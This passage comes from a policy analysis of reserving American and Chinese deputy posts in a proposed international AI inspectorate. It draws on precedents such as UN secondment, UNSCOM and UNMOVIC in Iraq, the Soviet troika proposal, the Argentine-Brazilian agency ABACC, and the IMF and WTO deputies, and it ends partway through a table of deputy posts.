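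A lending government can also prevent its national from staying. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official, joined the UN secretariat in 1977 on a five-year contract, which the UN extended by a year. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service. His superiors at the UN wanted to keep him, and a General Assembly resolution entitled staff with five years' good service to "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent appointment. But the Secretary-General let the contract lapse that December.

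Yakimetz lost before the administrative tribunal, which treated secondment as an agreement that also involved the lending government. In 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn that judgment, in the same opinion that interpreted the word "paramount" in Article 101 of the Charter. The Soviet Union did not have to prove that Yakimetz had done his work badly. A seconded deputy who broke with the home government could lose the international job as well as the one at home.

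A government can also detain its nationals when they go home. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the president of the police organisation Interpol, during a visit. Interpol announced his resignation while he was in custody, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. Meng was also a Chinese vice-minister, and no public evidence connects the case to his work at Interpol. His detention still showed other Chinese officials abroad that a high international office would not protect them.

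An American deputy would be unlikely to face prison for an unwelcome finding, but the United States could end the deputy's federal career or withhold a security clearance. If the deputy hoped to work for an American developer later, a damaging finding against that developer could also hurt the deputy's chances of being hired, even if no government objected to the finding.

### What studies of nationality measure

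Individual cases show that home states have influenced officials, but not how often nationality matters. Using records from 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, researchers measured how a country's staff numbers change when one of its nationals becomes an agency's head or deputy head. They compared each country's staff numbers at each agency before and after such appointments, allowing for trends that affected all countries.

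Having a national in one of these posts added about 4 percent a year to a country's professional staff. A country with 100 professionals at an agency would have about 20 more after five years. The number of support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, did not rise. The effect weakened after 2010 for rich countries and became clearer for developing ones, a group that included China. Countries that usually voted with the leader's home state in the General Assembly also tended to gain staff, so counting only the leader's compatriots would miss some of the effect.

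Home governments gave more voluntary money to agencies that their nationals led, and that money also brought jobs, so leaders may not have favoured their compatriots deliberately. The figures combine heads with deputies, who may have less influence over hiring. They also do not measure whether the additional staff changed any of the agencies' decisions.

Nationality has also affected how the European Union spends money. In *Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider studied the commissioners for agriculture, who were responsible for the largest fund in the EU budget. Having one of its nationals in the post raised a country's share of the total budget by about one percentage point, or some €850 million a year. These countries' shares had not been rising beforehand, so the increase is unlikely to have been part of an earlier trend.

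An official who clears a false report has to contradict a measurement, whereas one who hires a qualified compatriot or supports a subsidy that benefits farmers at home does not. These studies therefore give good reason to worry about a deputy's influence on staffing and site selection, where there is seldom a single right answer, but weaker reason to expect a deputy to deny what the instruments recorded.

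Judges' votes are a closer comparison, because judges apply rules to evidence and explain their conclusions. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found that judges voted for their own state about 90 percent of the time. Judges with no national tie to either side split their votes much more evenly between the two. Some of the judges who heard their own state's case had been appointed by that state for that case only, which is allowed when a state has no national on the bench. Governments are unlikely to appoint a judge they expect to vote against them, so part of the 90 percent must reflect selection rather than pressure.

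A judge's bias is also easier to contain than a deputy's. The International Court of Justice normally has fifteen judges, who vote publicly under their own names, so one biased vote rarely decides a case. A deputy may be the only person at that rank to read a draft, and may suggest changes that the board never sees. But judges often decide questions on which able lawyers disagree, while some of an inspectorate's questions would have measurable answers. A deputy's loyalty could more easily affect a finding on whether a model's test results show a dangerous ability than one on whether a data centre used more computing power than its owner declared.

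Sports judges, who make technical judgements in public, also show bias. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Eric Zitzewitz, 2006) found that Olympic judges gave athletes from their own country higher marks than other judges did. The size of the bias varied with the stakes, the scrutiny and how subjective the scoring was. Biased judges were less likely to be chosen for the Olympics in ski jumping, where the international federation made the choice, but more likely in figure skating, where national federations did. No home government can end a sports judge's career, but the comparison suggests that a deputy nominated by Washington or Beijing would be more partial than one the inspectorate picks itself.

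Governments also differ in the people they nominate. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026), in *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, collected data on more than 1,600 senior appointments to the UN system between 1950 and 2022. They argue that populist leaders prefer loyalists to experts, but that only powerful states can manage without the expertise. They tested this on UN ambassadors, who openly represent their governments, and not on secretariat officials.

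Populist governments were 10.5 percentage points less likely than others to send an ambassador whose highest degree came from an elite university. In countries whose economies were one standard deviation larger than average, the gap was 27 points. Populists in larger economies also chose ambassadors with about 1.5 fewer years of UN experience. The evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because the main tests use 730 observations and the 10.5-point estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. All eleven universities that counted as elite are in the United States or Britain, so the measure is a poor guide to Chinese appointments.

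If the pattern extends to secretariat posts, the other members of an AI inspectorate could not assume that an American deputy would be an experienced regulator like those who have run management at the IAEA. A loyalist with little technical knowledge might struggle to win an argument with the analysts about a draft, but could still tell the home government that inspectors were coming.

### Officials who displeased their governments

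Nationality does not determine what officials do. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had violated the rights of Mexican nationals on death row by failing to tell them they could contact their consulate. The American judge, Thomas Buergenthal, voted with the majority. His vote did not affect the outcome, but it made it harder for Americans to dismiss the judgment as foreign hostility.

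Feltman came to the UN directly from the US State Department. In August 2012 he accompanied Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to a summit in Tehran, although the American government had publicly discouraged Ban from going. The trip was awkward for Washington but involved no judgement of American conduct. Shevchenko and Yakimetz defied their government far more seriously, and both broke with it altogether.

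The IAEA's 2005 report on Egypt comes closest to the situation an AI inspectorate would face. Although the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, was Egyptian, the agency reported to the member states on its Board that Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and experiments, and called this a matter of concern.

The report on Egypt did not lead to a formal finding of non-compliance. The agency had treated South Korea in much the same way a few months earlier, after scientists there carried out undeclared experiments. ElBaradei had no national tie to South Korea, so the outcome for Egypt need not indicate favouritism. The Egyptian case shows that an official's nationality need not block an adverse report, but not whether nationality affected the wording.

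Senior officials probably act independently of their home governments more often than the record suggests. When a deputy clears an accurate report about their own country and its government says nothing, no dispute follows and historians have little to study. Successful interference also leaves little evidence, so counting the known cases would not show which is more common.

### What a clean report is worth

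Even occasional suppression makes an inspectorate's clean reports much less valuable. Suppose it inspects 100 developers, 20 of which are breaking the agreement. Inspectors catch 80 percent of violators and never accuse an innocent developer, so they find 16 and miss 4. If no findings are suppressed, the inspectorate issues 84 clean reports, 80 to innocent developers and 4 to violators. A developer with a clean report then has a 4.8 percent chance of being in violation.

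If a deputy suppresses half of the adverse findings, 8 of the 16 detected violators receive clean reports. Inspectors missed another 4, so 12 of the 92 developers with clean reports are violators, and the chance that a developer with a clean report is a violator rises to 13 percent. If the deputy suppresses all the adverse findings, every developer gets a clean report and the chance is 20 percent, the same as before the inspections.

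The same reasoning can be written as a formula. If *p* is the share of developers in violation, *d* the chance of detecting a violation and *s* the share of adverse findings that the deputy suppresses, the chance of a violation behind a clean report is

*p* × (1 − *d*(1 − *s*)) ÷ (1 − *pd*(1 − *s*)).

If a biased deputy suppresses a share *s* of findings, the effective detection rate falls from *d* to *d*(1 − *s*). In the example, suppressing half of the findings reduces the effective rate from 80 percent to 40 percent. A skilled inspectorate with a biased deputy is then no more useful than a clumsy one to anyone who reads only the reports.

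Even an honest deputy can make the reports less valuable if other governments doubt the deputy's honesty. Suppose they see a one in four chance that the deputy suppresses everything and a three in four chance that the deputy suppresses nothing. After a clean report, they would put the chance of a violation at 9.1 percent, nearly twice the original 4.8 percent, even if the deputy had never altered a report. An adverse report would be as convincing as before, because the example allows no false accusations. It might persuade doubters even more if it concerned the deputy's own country.

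These figures hold only if suppression does not change how developers behave. If violators expect the deputy to protect them, more developers may break the agreement. If the number of violators doubles to 40 and the deputy suppresses half of the adverse findings, inspectors detect 32 violators but the inspectorate reports only 16. That leaves 24 violators among the 84 developers with clean reports. The chance of a violation behind a clean report is then 29 percent, higher than the 20 percent that members would have estimated without an inspectorate.

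Suppression would probably affect only reports about the deputy's home state. If that state had 10 of the 100 developers, reports about those 10 could become worthless, but averaging over all 100 would hide most of the damage because reports about the other 90 could remain reliable. In an AI inspectorate with American and Chinese deputies, those 10 might include the developers that the other members most wanted to know about.

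## The American deputy in the UN inspections of Iraq

The closest precedent for a reserved post inside an inspectorate comes from Iraq. After an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, Security Council resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles before the council would lift an embargo on its oil. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected everything else and reported to the council. Until the council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, its deputy chairman was always an American serving under a chairman from another country.

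Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, was chairman until 1997, and Richard Butler, an Australian, succeeded him. The first deputy, Robert Gallucci, had helped draft resolution 687 and returned to senior State Department posts in 1992, according to *Interview with Robert Gallucci* (Sutterlin, 1998). Two other Americans then filled the post for a few months each. Charles Duelfer, on loan from the State Department, held it from October 1993 until the commission ended.

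In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), Duelfer recalled that the post "was seen as an American position" from the start. The United States had done the most to win the war, had the most resources and knew the most about Iraq. But no rule required an American. Crossette's *Russia Seeking Senior Role On Inspection Teams In Iraq* (1998) reported that the resolution that set up the commission mentioned a chairman and a deputy but not their nationalities. Ekéus also had some choice, since he received several names and interviewed Duelfer before picking him.

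### What an American deputy brought

UNSCOM started with no inspectors, no equipment and no maps of Iraq. The United States supplied maps, briefings and flights by a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane. The flights cost the American government about $7 million a year, which the UN did not repay. Washington wanted Iraq disarmed and would probably have given much of this help whoever the deputy was.

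Duelfer helped Ekéus deal with Washington. When some part of the American government sent Ekéus a message, Duelfer could tell him what had prompted it and what the officials really wanted. He also used this knowledge to put pressure on his own government. In November 1995 UNSCOM was planning an inspection that depended on American help, but the help kept failing to arrive. Duelfer urged Ekéus to cancel the inspection as a signal to Washington. Ekéus reluctantly agreed, and the American agencies became more helpful. The inspection went ahead the following March.

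Duelfer's contacts in Washington also helped UNSCOM gather evidence. Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former head of Iraqi military intelligence, had fled to northern Iraq, and Duelfer pressed U.S. officials until they helped him get there. In February 1995 he and two UNSCOM colleagues questioned Samarrai for hours. They learned that Iraq had probably not declared everything, and what kinds of documents might prove it.

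Iraq, too, found the American deputy useful. The American government refused to talk to Iraq, so Iraqi diplomats treated Duelfer as a senior American they could meet regularly, although he had no authority to speak for Washington. He could tell them how American officials were likely to react, and he learned from them how much support they thought they had in the Security Council.

Duelfer served both the United States and UNSCOM, and did not hide it. When asked whether "we" in his account of the Samarrai interview meant the Americans or UNSCOM, he replied, "I had a divided mind on this," then explained that the interview had been UNSCOM's.

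### Decisions the deputy could not control

By Duelfer's account, Ekéus, the chairman of UNSCOM, let staff come to him directly, so Duelfer, as deputy, had no power to hold up a draft. Ekéus was just as protective of his authority when governments gave him advice. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he said that he listened to individual permanent members but told them that only a joint decision of the council could force him to act.

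The clearest test of the deputy's influence came in the spring of 1995, after UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported tons of growth medium, a material for culturing bacteria that laboratories normally buy by the kilogram. Iraqi officials blamed careless clerks. They then offered to satisfy Ekéus about biological weapons if his June report to the council was favourable, and he agreed. Duelfer and some colleagues objected, partly because of what Samarrai had told them. Ekéus issued the report anyway, in wording vague enough for readers to draw their own conclusions.

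In July, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme but denied putting the agents into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamal, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had directed much of Iraq's weapons development, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials panicked about what he might reveal and gave UNSCOM a large collection of documents from his chicken farm. The inspectors learned from these documents how much they had missed.

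Duelfer considered the June report a mistake. It did bring the first Iraqi admission, though, and Ekéus points out that UNSCOM had told the council about the biological programme before Kamal defected. Whoever was right about the tactics, the chairman, who came from a neutral country, had softened the report as part of a bargain with Iraq, and his American deputy had wanted a tougher one. Duelfer's objection suited his government, which wanted Iraq to meet further conditions before the embargo ended, but he also had good evidence for it, so it would have been wrong to discount his view because he was American.

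The two men disagreed again in June 1996. After Kamal's defection, UNSCOM had begun surprise inspections of Iraqi security services that it suspected of hiding weapons and documents. The chief inspector, Nikita Smidovich, was Russian, although Russia was one of the council members most sympathetic to Iraq. When Iraq kept his team out of several sites, the United States began building support in the council for a serious military response. Ekéus went to Baghdad and returned with a signed promise of immediate and unconditional access. He also agreed to limit how many inspectors could enter a site that Iraq declared sensitive, and to make them wait outside until a senior Iraqi official arrived, which meant a wait of about an hour and a half in Baghdad.

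Duelfer thought that these concessions destroyed the last chance of agreement on using force. He acknowledged that his close view of Washington's efforts might have influenced his judgement, and that Ekéus would have answered that some access was better than none. Duelfer saw the matter as American officials did without needing instructions from them, but he could only argue for his view because the decision was Ekéus's.

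That protection depended on an unusually hands-on chairman and a small staff. Hans Blix, who headed UNSCOM's successor, said in Yale-UN Oral History's *Hans Blix* (2000) that a larger and longer-lasting organisation could not refer every problem in the field directly to its head. An AI inspectorate with hundreds of staff would also have to delegate, so its deputies would have more control over findings than Duelfer did.

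### Inspectors on government payrolls

Duelfer was one of many government employees at UNSCOM. Its former spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said in Yale-UN Oral History's *Ewen Buchanan* (2001) that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid only support staff such as secretaries and travel clerks. The British Foreign Office paid Buchanan's salary. Inspectors in Iraq received about $100 a day from the UN for hotels and other local costs.

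UNSCOM's experts signed contracts that barred them from taking instructions from their governments or passing on information without permission. Ekéus believed most of them complied. Duelfer was less confident, and answered "Frankly, a lot" when asked how much information went back to governments through their nationals.

He still defended secondment, because a chairman could telephone a government and have a troublesome expert home within two days. Dismissing a UN employee was much harder. Kamal had said that Iraq was paying one of UNSCOM's translators, but a defector's word would not have survived the UN's appeals procedure. Duelfer later became certain that Iraq had also paid another person on the UN payroll. Quick removal is useful, but only after somebody has noticed a leak, and the threat of being sent home does little to deter an inspector from reporting to his own government.

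Some information reached governments through ordinary cooperation. Inspectors travelled to Iraq through Bahrain, where the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway. It offered maps, cameras and a secure place to plan surprise visits, and each chief inspector decided whether to use it. Duelfer did not doubt that the four governments learned something from talking with the inspectors, since it was hard for inspectors to ask for help without revealing what they were looking for.

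The most damaging allegations concerned electronic eavesdropping. UNSCOM intercepted Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding material from its inspectors. Ekéus said he had made this a multinational effort and had not wanted it to be American. In January 1999, allegations emerged that American intelligence had used its cooperation with UNSCOM for its own purposes. Ekéus did not know whether this was true but called any such operation "stupid beyond belief", because it allowed Russia and others to attack UNSCOM.

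Blix, who did not investigate the matter, spoke only of allegations. Lynch (2000) went further in the *Washington Post* article *Swede Hans Blix to Lead*, writing that revelations of secret intelligence-gathering for the United States had discredited UNSCOM with many diplomats. Whether or not the allegations were true, an intelligence agency would not have needed the deputy's post to spy through UNSCOM, because it could have used a technician who installed receivers. However, having an American deputy made it easier to believe that Washington controlled the whole organisation.

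### Russia asks for a deputy

By 1997 Iraq was complaining that "Anglo-Saxons" dominated UNSCOM, whose chairman was by then an Australian. That October Iraq barred American inspectors and objected to the U-2 flights. UNSCOM withdrew its staff, and Russia took the lead in ending the crisis.

UNSCOM also had a panel of part-time commissioners from various countries, who were supposed to give their personal views. At an emergency session during the crisis, the Russian commissioner proposed that UNSCOM have five deputies, one from each permanent member, saying this would make it more effective and efficient. Duelfer was sure he was following instructions. Other commissioners' independence was also doubtful. Paul Hatt acknowledges in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001) that he held a senior post in the defence ministry of Britain, a permanent member, during his roughly three years as a commissioner.

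The proposal for five deputies failed. France suggested two, according to Crossette, and assigned a political adviser to UNSCOM's headquarters. On 4 March 1998 Russia's UN ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, wrote to Secretary-General Kofi Annan asking for a Russian to serve as deputy alongside Duelfer. The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, said that the United States would veto the request if it came before the council. Although an American held the only deputy's post, he and other American officials called the request an attempt to politicise UNSCOM and said that Butler, the chairman, should decide such appointments, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Seeks High-Ranking UNSCOM Post*.

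The United States had better reasons to refuse a Russian deputy than the ones it gave publicly. UNSCOM staff suspected that confidential inspection plans had reached Iraq through the Russian embassy in Baghdad. Inspectors had also found a document indicating that Russia and Iraq had discussed a sale of equipment that could be used to make biological weapons. Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars for arms, and Russia had agreed to develop Iraqi oil fields, so Russia stood to gain if sanctions ended. A Russian deputy who knew where inspectors were going next would have been a serious risk. Russia could reply that an American deputy was a risk for similar reasons.

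Russia then tried for a different post. In April 1998 it asked Butler to appoint a Russian as a special political adviser, who would probably have played a major part in planning inspections, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Lobbies for UN Advisor Post in Iraq*. Russia had also offered aircraft for flights over Iraq and a list of Russian experts to serve as inspectors. It evidently wanted someone involved in choosing sites more than it wanted a particular title.

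Russia obtained no deputy, and relations between Iraq and UNSCOM soon collapsed. In August 1998 Iraq confined inspectors to routine monitoring of sites they already knew. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned.

### UNMOVIC's answer

Resolution 1284 of December 1999 replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Russia, China and France abstained. Ekéus later said Britain had forced UNSCOM's dissolution despite American doubts, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official investigation of the Iraq war.

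The permanent members first disagreed about the chairman. The council could not agree on any of 25 names, so Annan nominated Ekéus in January 2000. Russia, China and France objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Says 'No' to Ekeus*. Lavrov said that the inspections needed "a new beginning and not an old ending", while China wanted more attention given to candidates from developing countries. France then proposed Blix, who had led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, and all five permanent members accepted him, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Appoints Head of New Iraq Commission* (2000). The three governments objected to Ekéus because he had run UNSCOM and they wanted a break with it. His nationality cannot have been the reason, since Blix was also a Swedish diplomat with long experience of arms control.

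The United Nations (2000) organisational plan, published that April, made most staff UN employees, whom Article 100 of the Charter bars from taking instructions from governments. UNMOVIC could use experts whom governments supplied free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. A single office would receive intelligence from governments. UNMOVIC could not give them intelligence in return, though its staff could tell them what kind of information UNMOVIC needed.

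The plan also left out a standing deputy chairman, so there was no such post for a government to claim. Whenever Blix planned to be away, he would name a senior official to act for him. When Blix left in mid-2003, Demetrius Perricos, a Greek who had worked for the IAEA and led early UNSCOM inspections, became acting chairman.

Russia still pressed for a group of political advisers inside UNMOVIC to deal with friction with Iraq, and Lavrov complained that the plan lacked one. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, Blix said he had refused. He would have senior advisers who understood the positions of Washington, Moscow and Beijing, but if they disagreed, he would decide. The council approved the plan, and Blix said he had heard no criticism of his senior appointments.

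The permanent members did get seats on the College of Commissioners, a group of outside experts and officials who advised the chairman. UNMOVIC's list names sixteen commissioners, including one national of each permanent member. Blix had to consult the commissioners on each quarterly report before sending it to the council. They did not vote, and he could overrule them. He hoped disagreements would emerge there while there was still time to settle them.

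The college gave governments some of what a deputy's post would have given them. Several commissioners were government officials, such as Cong Guang, the first Chinese member, who worked in China's foreign ministry, so their governments could learn early what a report was likely to contain and argue about its wording. Unlike a deputy, a commissioner had no staff to direct and no part in choosing sites, and the plan restricted details of coming inspections to those who needed them. An AI inspectorate could use a similar college to offer the United States and China early information about reports, but it would be a poor substitute for a deputy's post for a government that wanted advance warning of inspections.

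### Which cause did the damage

The deputy's nationality alone cannot explain why UNSCOM failed, because the deputy was also an American in its successful years. Under Ekéus, UNSCOM destroyed large weapons stocks and production plants with the council's support, and he recalled President Jacques Chirac of France promising to back him in 1995. The council became divided later, as sanctions dragged on, Iraq offered oil and trade to friendly governments, and the United States seemed unlikely to end the embargo even if Iraq complied. Once critics had these other reasons to object, they could also point to the American deputy.

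Secondment and intelligence ties did more direct harm, since they let information reach governments regardless of what the deputy did. They would have mattered less if the council had stayed united. We cannot tell from the comparison with UNMOVIC how much each cause contributed, because the council changed the chairman, the payroll, the handling of intelligence and the deputy's post all at once.

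Removing the American deputy was not enough to win Iraq's acceptance of UNMOVIC. When the council chose Blix, Iraq's UN ambassador said, "Devil or angel, the new chairman will not change much." Iraq wanted an end to sanctions, American and British bombing, and the no-fly zones. It kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when it faced the threat of an American invasion.

American-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, before UNMOVIC had finished its work. Annan ordered the inspectors out just before the invasion. The Bush administration had accused Blix of hindering its efforts to win support for the war. Afterwards it sent its own teams to search for weapons and saw "no immediate role" for Blix's inspectors, according to The Vindicator's *Inspector and U.S. disagree over role*. A year later UNMOVIC's future was still unresolved, according to *Preserving UNMOVIC* (Findlay, 2004).

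An American deputy might not have kept Washington committed to the inspections. The United States also used force in December 1998, when Duelfer was deputy. Butler had just reported that Iraq was not cooperating, so the American government and the inspectorate broadly agreed about Iraq's conduct. UNSCOM's record therefore does not show whether an American deputy could have persuaded Washington to accept a conclusion that it disliked. Duelfer did deliver such a conclusion in 2004, when he reported that Iraq had held no stockpiles of banned weapons at the start of the war, but he did so as the head of the American search teams.

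Even a successful American deputy at UNSCOM would be an imperfect model for an AI inspectorate, because UNSCOM inspected Iraq and not the United States. It came closest to judging the permanent members when it asked which countries had supplied Iraq's weapons programmes. Some council members refused to answer questions about what they had sold. UNSCOM avoided discussing suppliers in public, and Ekéus removed the names of foreign companies from inspection reports before sharing them with governments. An AI inspectorate could not keep the American and Chinese developers out of its reports, since they would be the main subject. Its American deputy would have to handle evidence against American companies, which was never a central part of Duelfer's job.

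## What happens when rival powers are given matching posts

Russia's proposal for five deputies, one from each permanent member, failed, so the inspections of Iraq never showed whether a deputy from a second great power could balance the American one. Other organisations have given rivals matching posts, or considered doing so. The results depended largely on whether the holders could block decisions, whose conduct they could examine, and how many other states were members.

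### Khrushchev's plan for three Secretaries-General

In autumn 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three officials, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states. Diplomats called the plan the "troika". The three were to act only in ways that respected every group's interests, so each would in effect have had a veto. The British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, objected that this would extend the Security Council's veto into the secretariat.

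The quarrel began over the Congo. In July 1960 the council authorised the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, to give the newly independent Congolese government military assistance. That government split into rival factions, each with foreign supporters, and the council's resolution gave Hammarskjöld little guidance on which to deal with. Khrushchev accused him of using UN troops to help the colonial powers.

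In the speech recorded in the UN General Assembly's *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960), Khrushchev said that appointing a better person would not solve the problem, because nobody could be impartial among three groups of states with different interests and moral codes. He said Western governments would understandably have no faith in a Secretary-General from a socialist country, and asked why they expected the Soviet Union to trust theirs.

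Khrushchev also answered the objection that three heads would paralyse the UN. He argued that the need for agreement would push them towards wise decisions, and that a decision serving only one group would be unrealistic because that group could not impose it by force. This argument is reasonable for sending troops but much weaker for an inspectorate's findings, since inspectors do not need a state's agreement to establish that one of its developers broke a limit.

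Khrushchev's strongest example concerned disarmament. The Soviet Union accepted in principle that an international armed force should follow a disarmament agreement, but he would not let its use depend on one man's conscience. He feared that Americans might in effect command the force and want to send it into the Soviet Union. A government asked to admit AI inspectors to its most valuable data centres might similarly demand a share in directing the inspectors.

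### Hammarskjöld's reply

Hammarskjöld refused to resign. In a lecture at Oxford in May 1961, he responded to a remark, attributed to Khrushchev by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". He warned in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961) that accepting this view would take the world back to 1919, before the League of Nations created an international civil service.

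States had already considered and rejected several ways of dividing a secretariat among governments. An early plan for the League would have had nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, take turns serving its Council. In 1945 the conference that drafted the UN Charter turned down a proposal to choose deputies the same way as the Secretary-General. Opponents of the proposal feared that the deputies would answer to the bodies that elected them rather than to him.

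A commission preparing for the UN's opening then rejected a proposal to require a government's consent before the UN hired one of its nationals. The proposal's sponsor had argued that the secretariat needed governments' confidence, and that officials would still be independent once appointed. That argument is close to the modern case for reserved posts. Most of the commission's members thought a right of consent would let governments pressure the Secretary-General.

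In his main argument, Hammarskjöld distinguished an official's opinions from the official's actions. International civil servants may have sympathies and ideals, he said, but they must be aware of them and stop them from influencing their work, as judges do. Two weeks later he told reporters that there was no neutral man, but there could be "neutral action by the right kind of man".

Besides his conscience, he relied on the Charter, international law and earlier UN decisions, which narrowed the choices he had to make himself. He also consulted national delegations privately. For the UN operations in Egypt and the Congo, he set up advisory committees of governments with differing positions. They gave him much of his guidance, but he kept the final decision. He admitted that this still left enough room for personal judgement to expose the secretariat to accusations of bias.

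Hammarskjöld's lecture gives a good answer to the claim that impartial action is impossible, but it is less helpful to a government that cannot tell whether an official is acting impartially. He said that if respect for law and truth brought an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict was a sign of neutrality. But a biased official would also come into conflict with governments, and the Soviet government might not be able to tell the two apart. The advisory committees were more useful because their members could hear Hammarskjöld's reasons and challenge them.

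### U Thant's advisers

A compromise was taking shape before Hammarskjöld died in September 1961. It kept a single Secretary-General but gave him five under-secretaries, three from countries outside the power blocs, which evidently left one each for the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1961), Hammarskjöld had told American delegates he intended to keep the right to appoint the under-secretaries. After his death, African and Asian members promoted the plan, and the CIA's analysts thought their support and strong Western opposition to the troika might have persuaded Moscow to accept U Thant of Burma with five advisers.

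The new Secretary-General's origin mattered too. According to the United Nations' *U Thant*, a history of his time in office, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to drop the troika if the next Secretary-General came from a non-Western country. Moscow next asked for a college of senior officials representing the blocs, and U Thant then refused to let governments choose his team. On 3 November 1961 the Security Council recommended him as acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term (UN General Assembly, 1961).

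In his acceptance speech, U Thant named two "principal advisers", the American Ralph Bunche and the Soviet official Georgy Arkadev. By the end of December he had added officials from Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic. The eight advisers met about once a month and could not overrule him. Within a year he quietly let the meetings lapse.

Bunche had more influence than Arkadev, though they held the same title. U Thant depended so heavily on Bunche that in 1966 he threatened to leave if Bunche retired. That year Soviet officials complained that their latest under-secretary, Aleksei Nesterenko, was never brought to the Secretary-General's floor. They asked for an advisory board on which Nesterenko would sit with Bunche and two other senior officials, though ideally they also wanted Bunche to retire. U Thant kept full control of his appointments, and Moscow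 accepted a second term for him because it could not decide on another candidate.

The compromise helped to end a deadlock over the UN's top job, although a non-Western Secretary-General may have mattered more to Moscow than an adviser. The Soviet Union and France each had an adviser, but both kept refusing to pay for the Congo operation. By 1964 some members of the US Congress wanted the UN to take away the votes of states in arrears, and the General Assembly avoided a confrontation by holding no votes that session. The advisers did not win over Khrushchev either. After seeing U Thant handle the Cuban Missile Crisis, he came to think of him as probably the best Secretary-General he could get.

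### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil have held equal places in a shared nuclear inspectorate since 1991. Under military rule, both countries had built plants to enrich uranium without international inspection. The elected governments that followed created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which checks that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons.

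ABACC's top post, Secretary, alternates every year between an Argentine and a Brazilian. Agustín Arbor González of Argentina signed the Secretary's message in the agency's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), and Marco Marzo of Brazil signed the one in the *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The commission that supervises the secretariat has two members from each country, so either country can prevent a majority.

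ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, as the website latin-america.jp explains. Most inspectors have other jobs in their own country's nuclear sector, but ABACC treats them as officers of its secretariat while they are on a mission. An Argentine inspector may still feel loyal to Argentina, but that loyalty is a reason to inspect Brazilian sites more closely.

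Much of the work is accounting, which an Argentine and a Brazilian can do together even if they distrust each other. According to NTI, both countries send the agency reports on changes in their stocks, on the balance over a period and on the material physically present. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships out 15, it should have 105 left. If inspectors find only 103, they must determine whether the missing 2 kilograms reflect a measurement error, a loss or a diversion. They can carry out special inspections if a discrepancy is serious.

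The agency carried out 107 inspections and 62 technical visits in 2021, according to ABACC (2022). In 2023 it trained 81 inspectors. By the end of 2024 it owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras at the two countries' sites.

Two neighbours could also agree to overlook each other's violations, so other states need a separate reason to believe the results. The IAEA provides one under a 1991 agreement with Argentina, Brazil and ABACC. Both agencies can inspect the same sites, and the IAEA reaches its own conclusions. They run some inspections jointly, including unannounced ones. If an Argentine Secretary and a Brazilian deputy decided to hide a discrepancy, they would also have to hide it from IAEA inspectors, who work for neither country.

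The two governments had built trust before they set up the agency. In 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants. The Asan Institute's *Transparency and Confidence Building in a Nuclear Weapons Free Zone* credits the arrangement's success to cooperation with the IAEA and a policy of openness at the highest level. The two countries were also fairly evenly matched, and neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect. The United States and China are evenly matched in some respects, but they have not shown each other their most advanced AI systems.

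ABACC has never publicly accused either country of diverting material, so nobody knows how a commission with two members from each side would handle such a case, which would be its hardest test. If one country seriously breaches the founding agreement, the other can suspend or end it and notify the UN and the Organization of American States. That threat may deter cheating, but carrying it out could end the inspections.

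Outsiders have sometimes wanted more than the two neighbours asked of each other. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology, and Brazil and the agency negotiated a compromise. Brazil and Argentina have also declined to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, citing ABACC as one reason they do not need it.

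### American and Chinese deputies at the IMF and WTO

The IMF, which lends to governments and reviews their economic policies, has had American and Chinese deputies for over a decade, and so has the WTO. The table shows the posts and their latest holders.

| Post | State | Since | Latest holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF First Deputy Managing Director | United States | 1994 | Daniel Katz, from October 2025 |
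| IMF Deputy Managing Director | China | 2011 | Liao Min, due to start on 1 December 2026 |
| WTO Deputy Director-General | United States | 1995 | Jennifer Nordquist, from 2025 |
| WTO Deputy Director-General | China | 2013 | Zhang Xiangchen, from 2021 |

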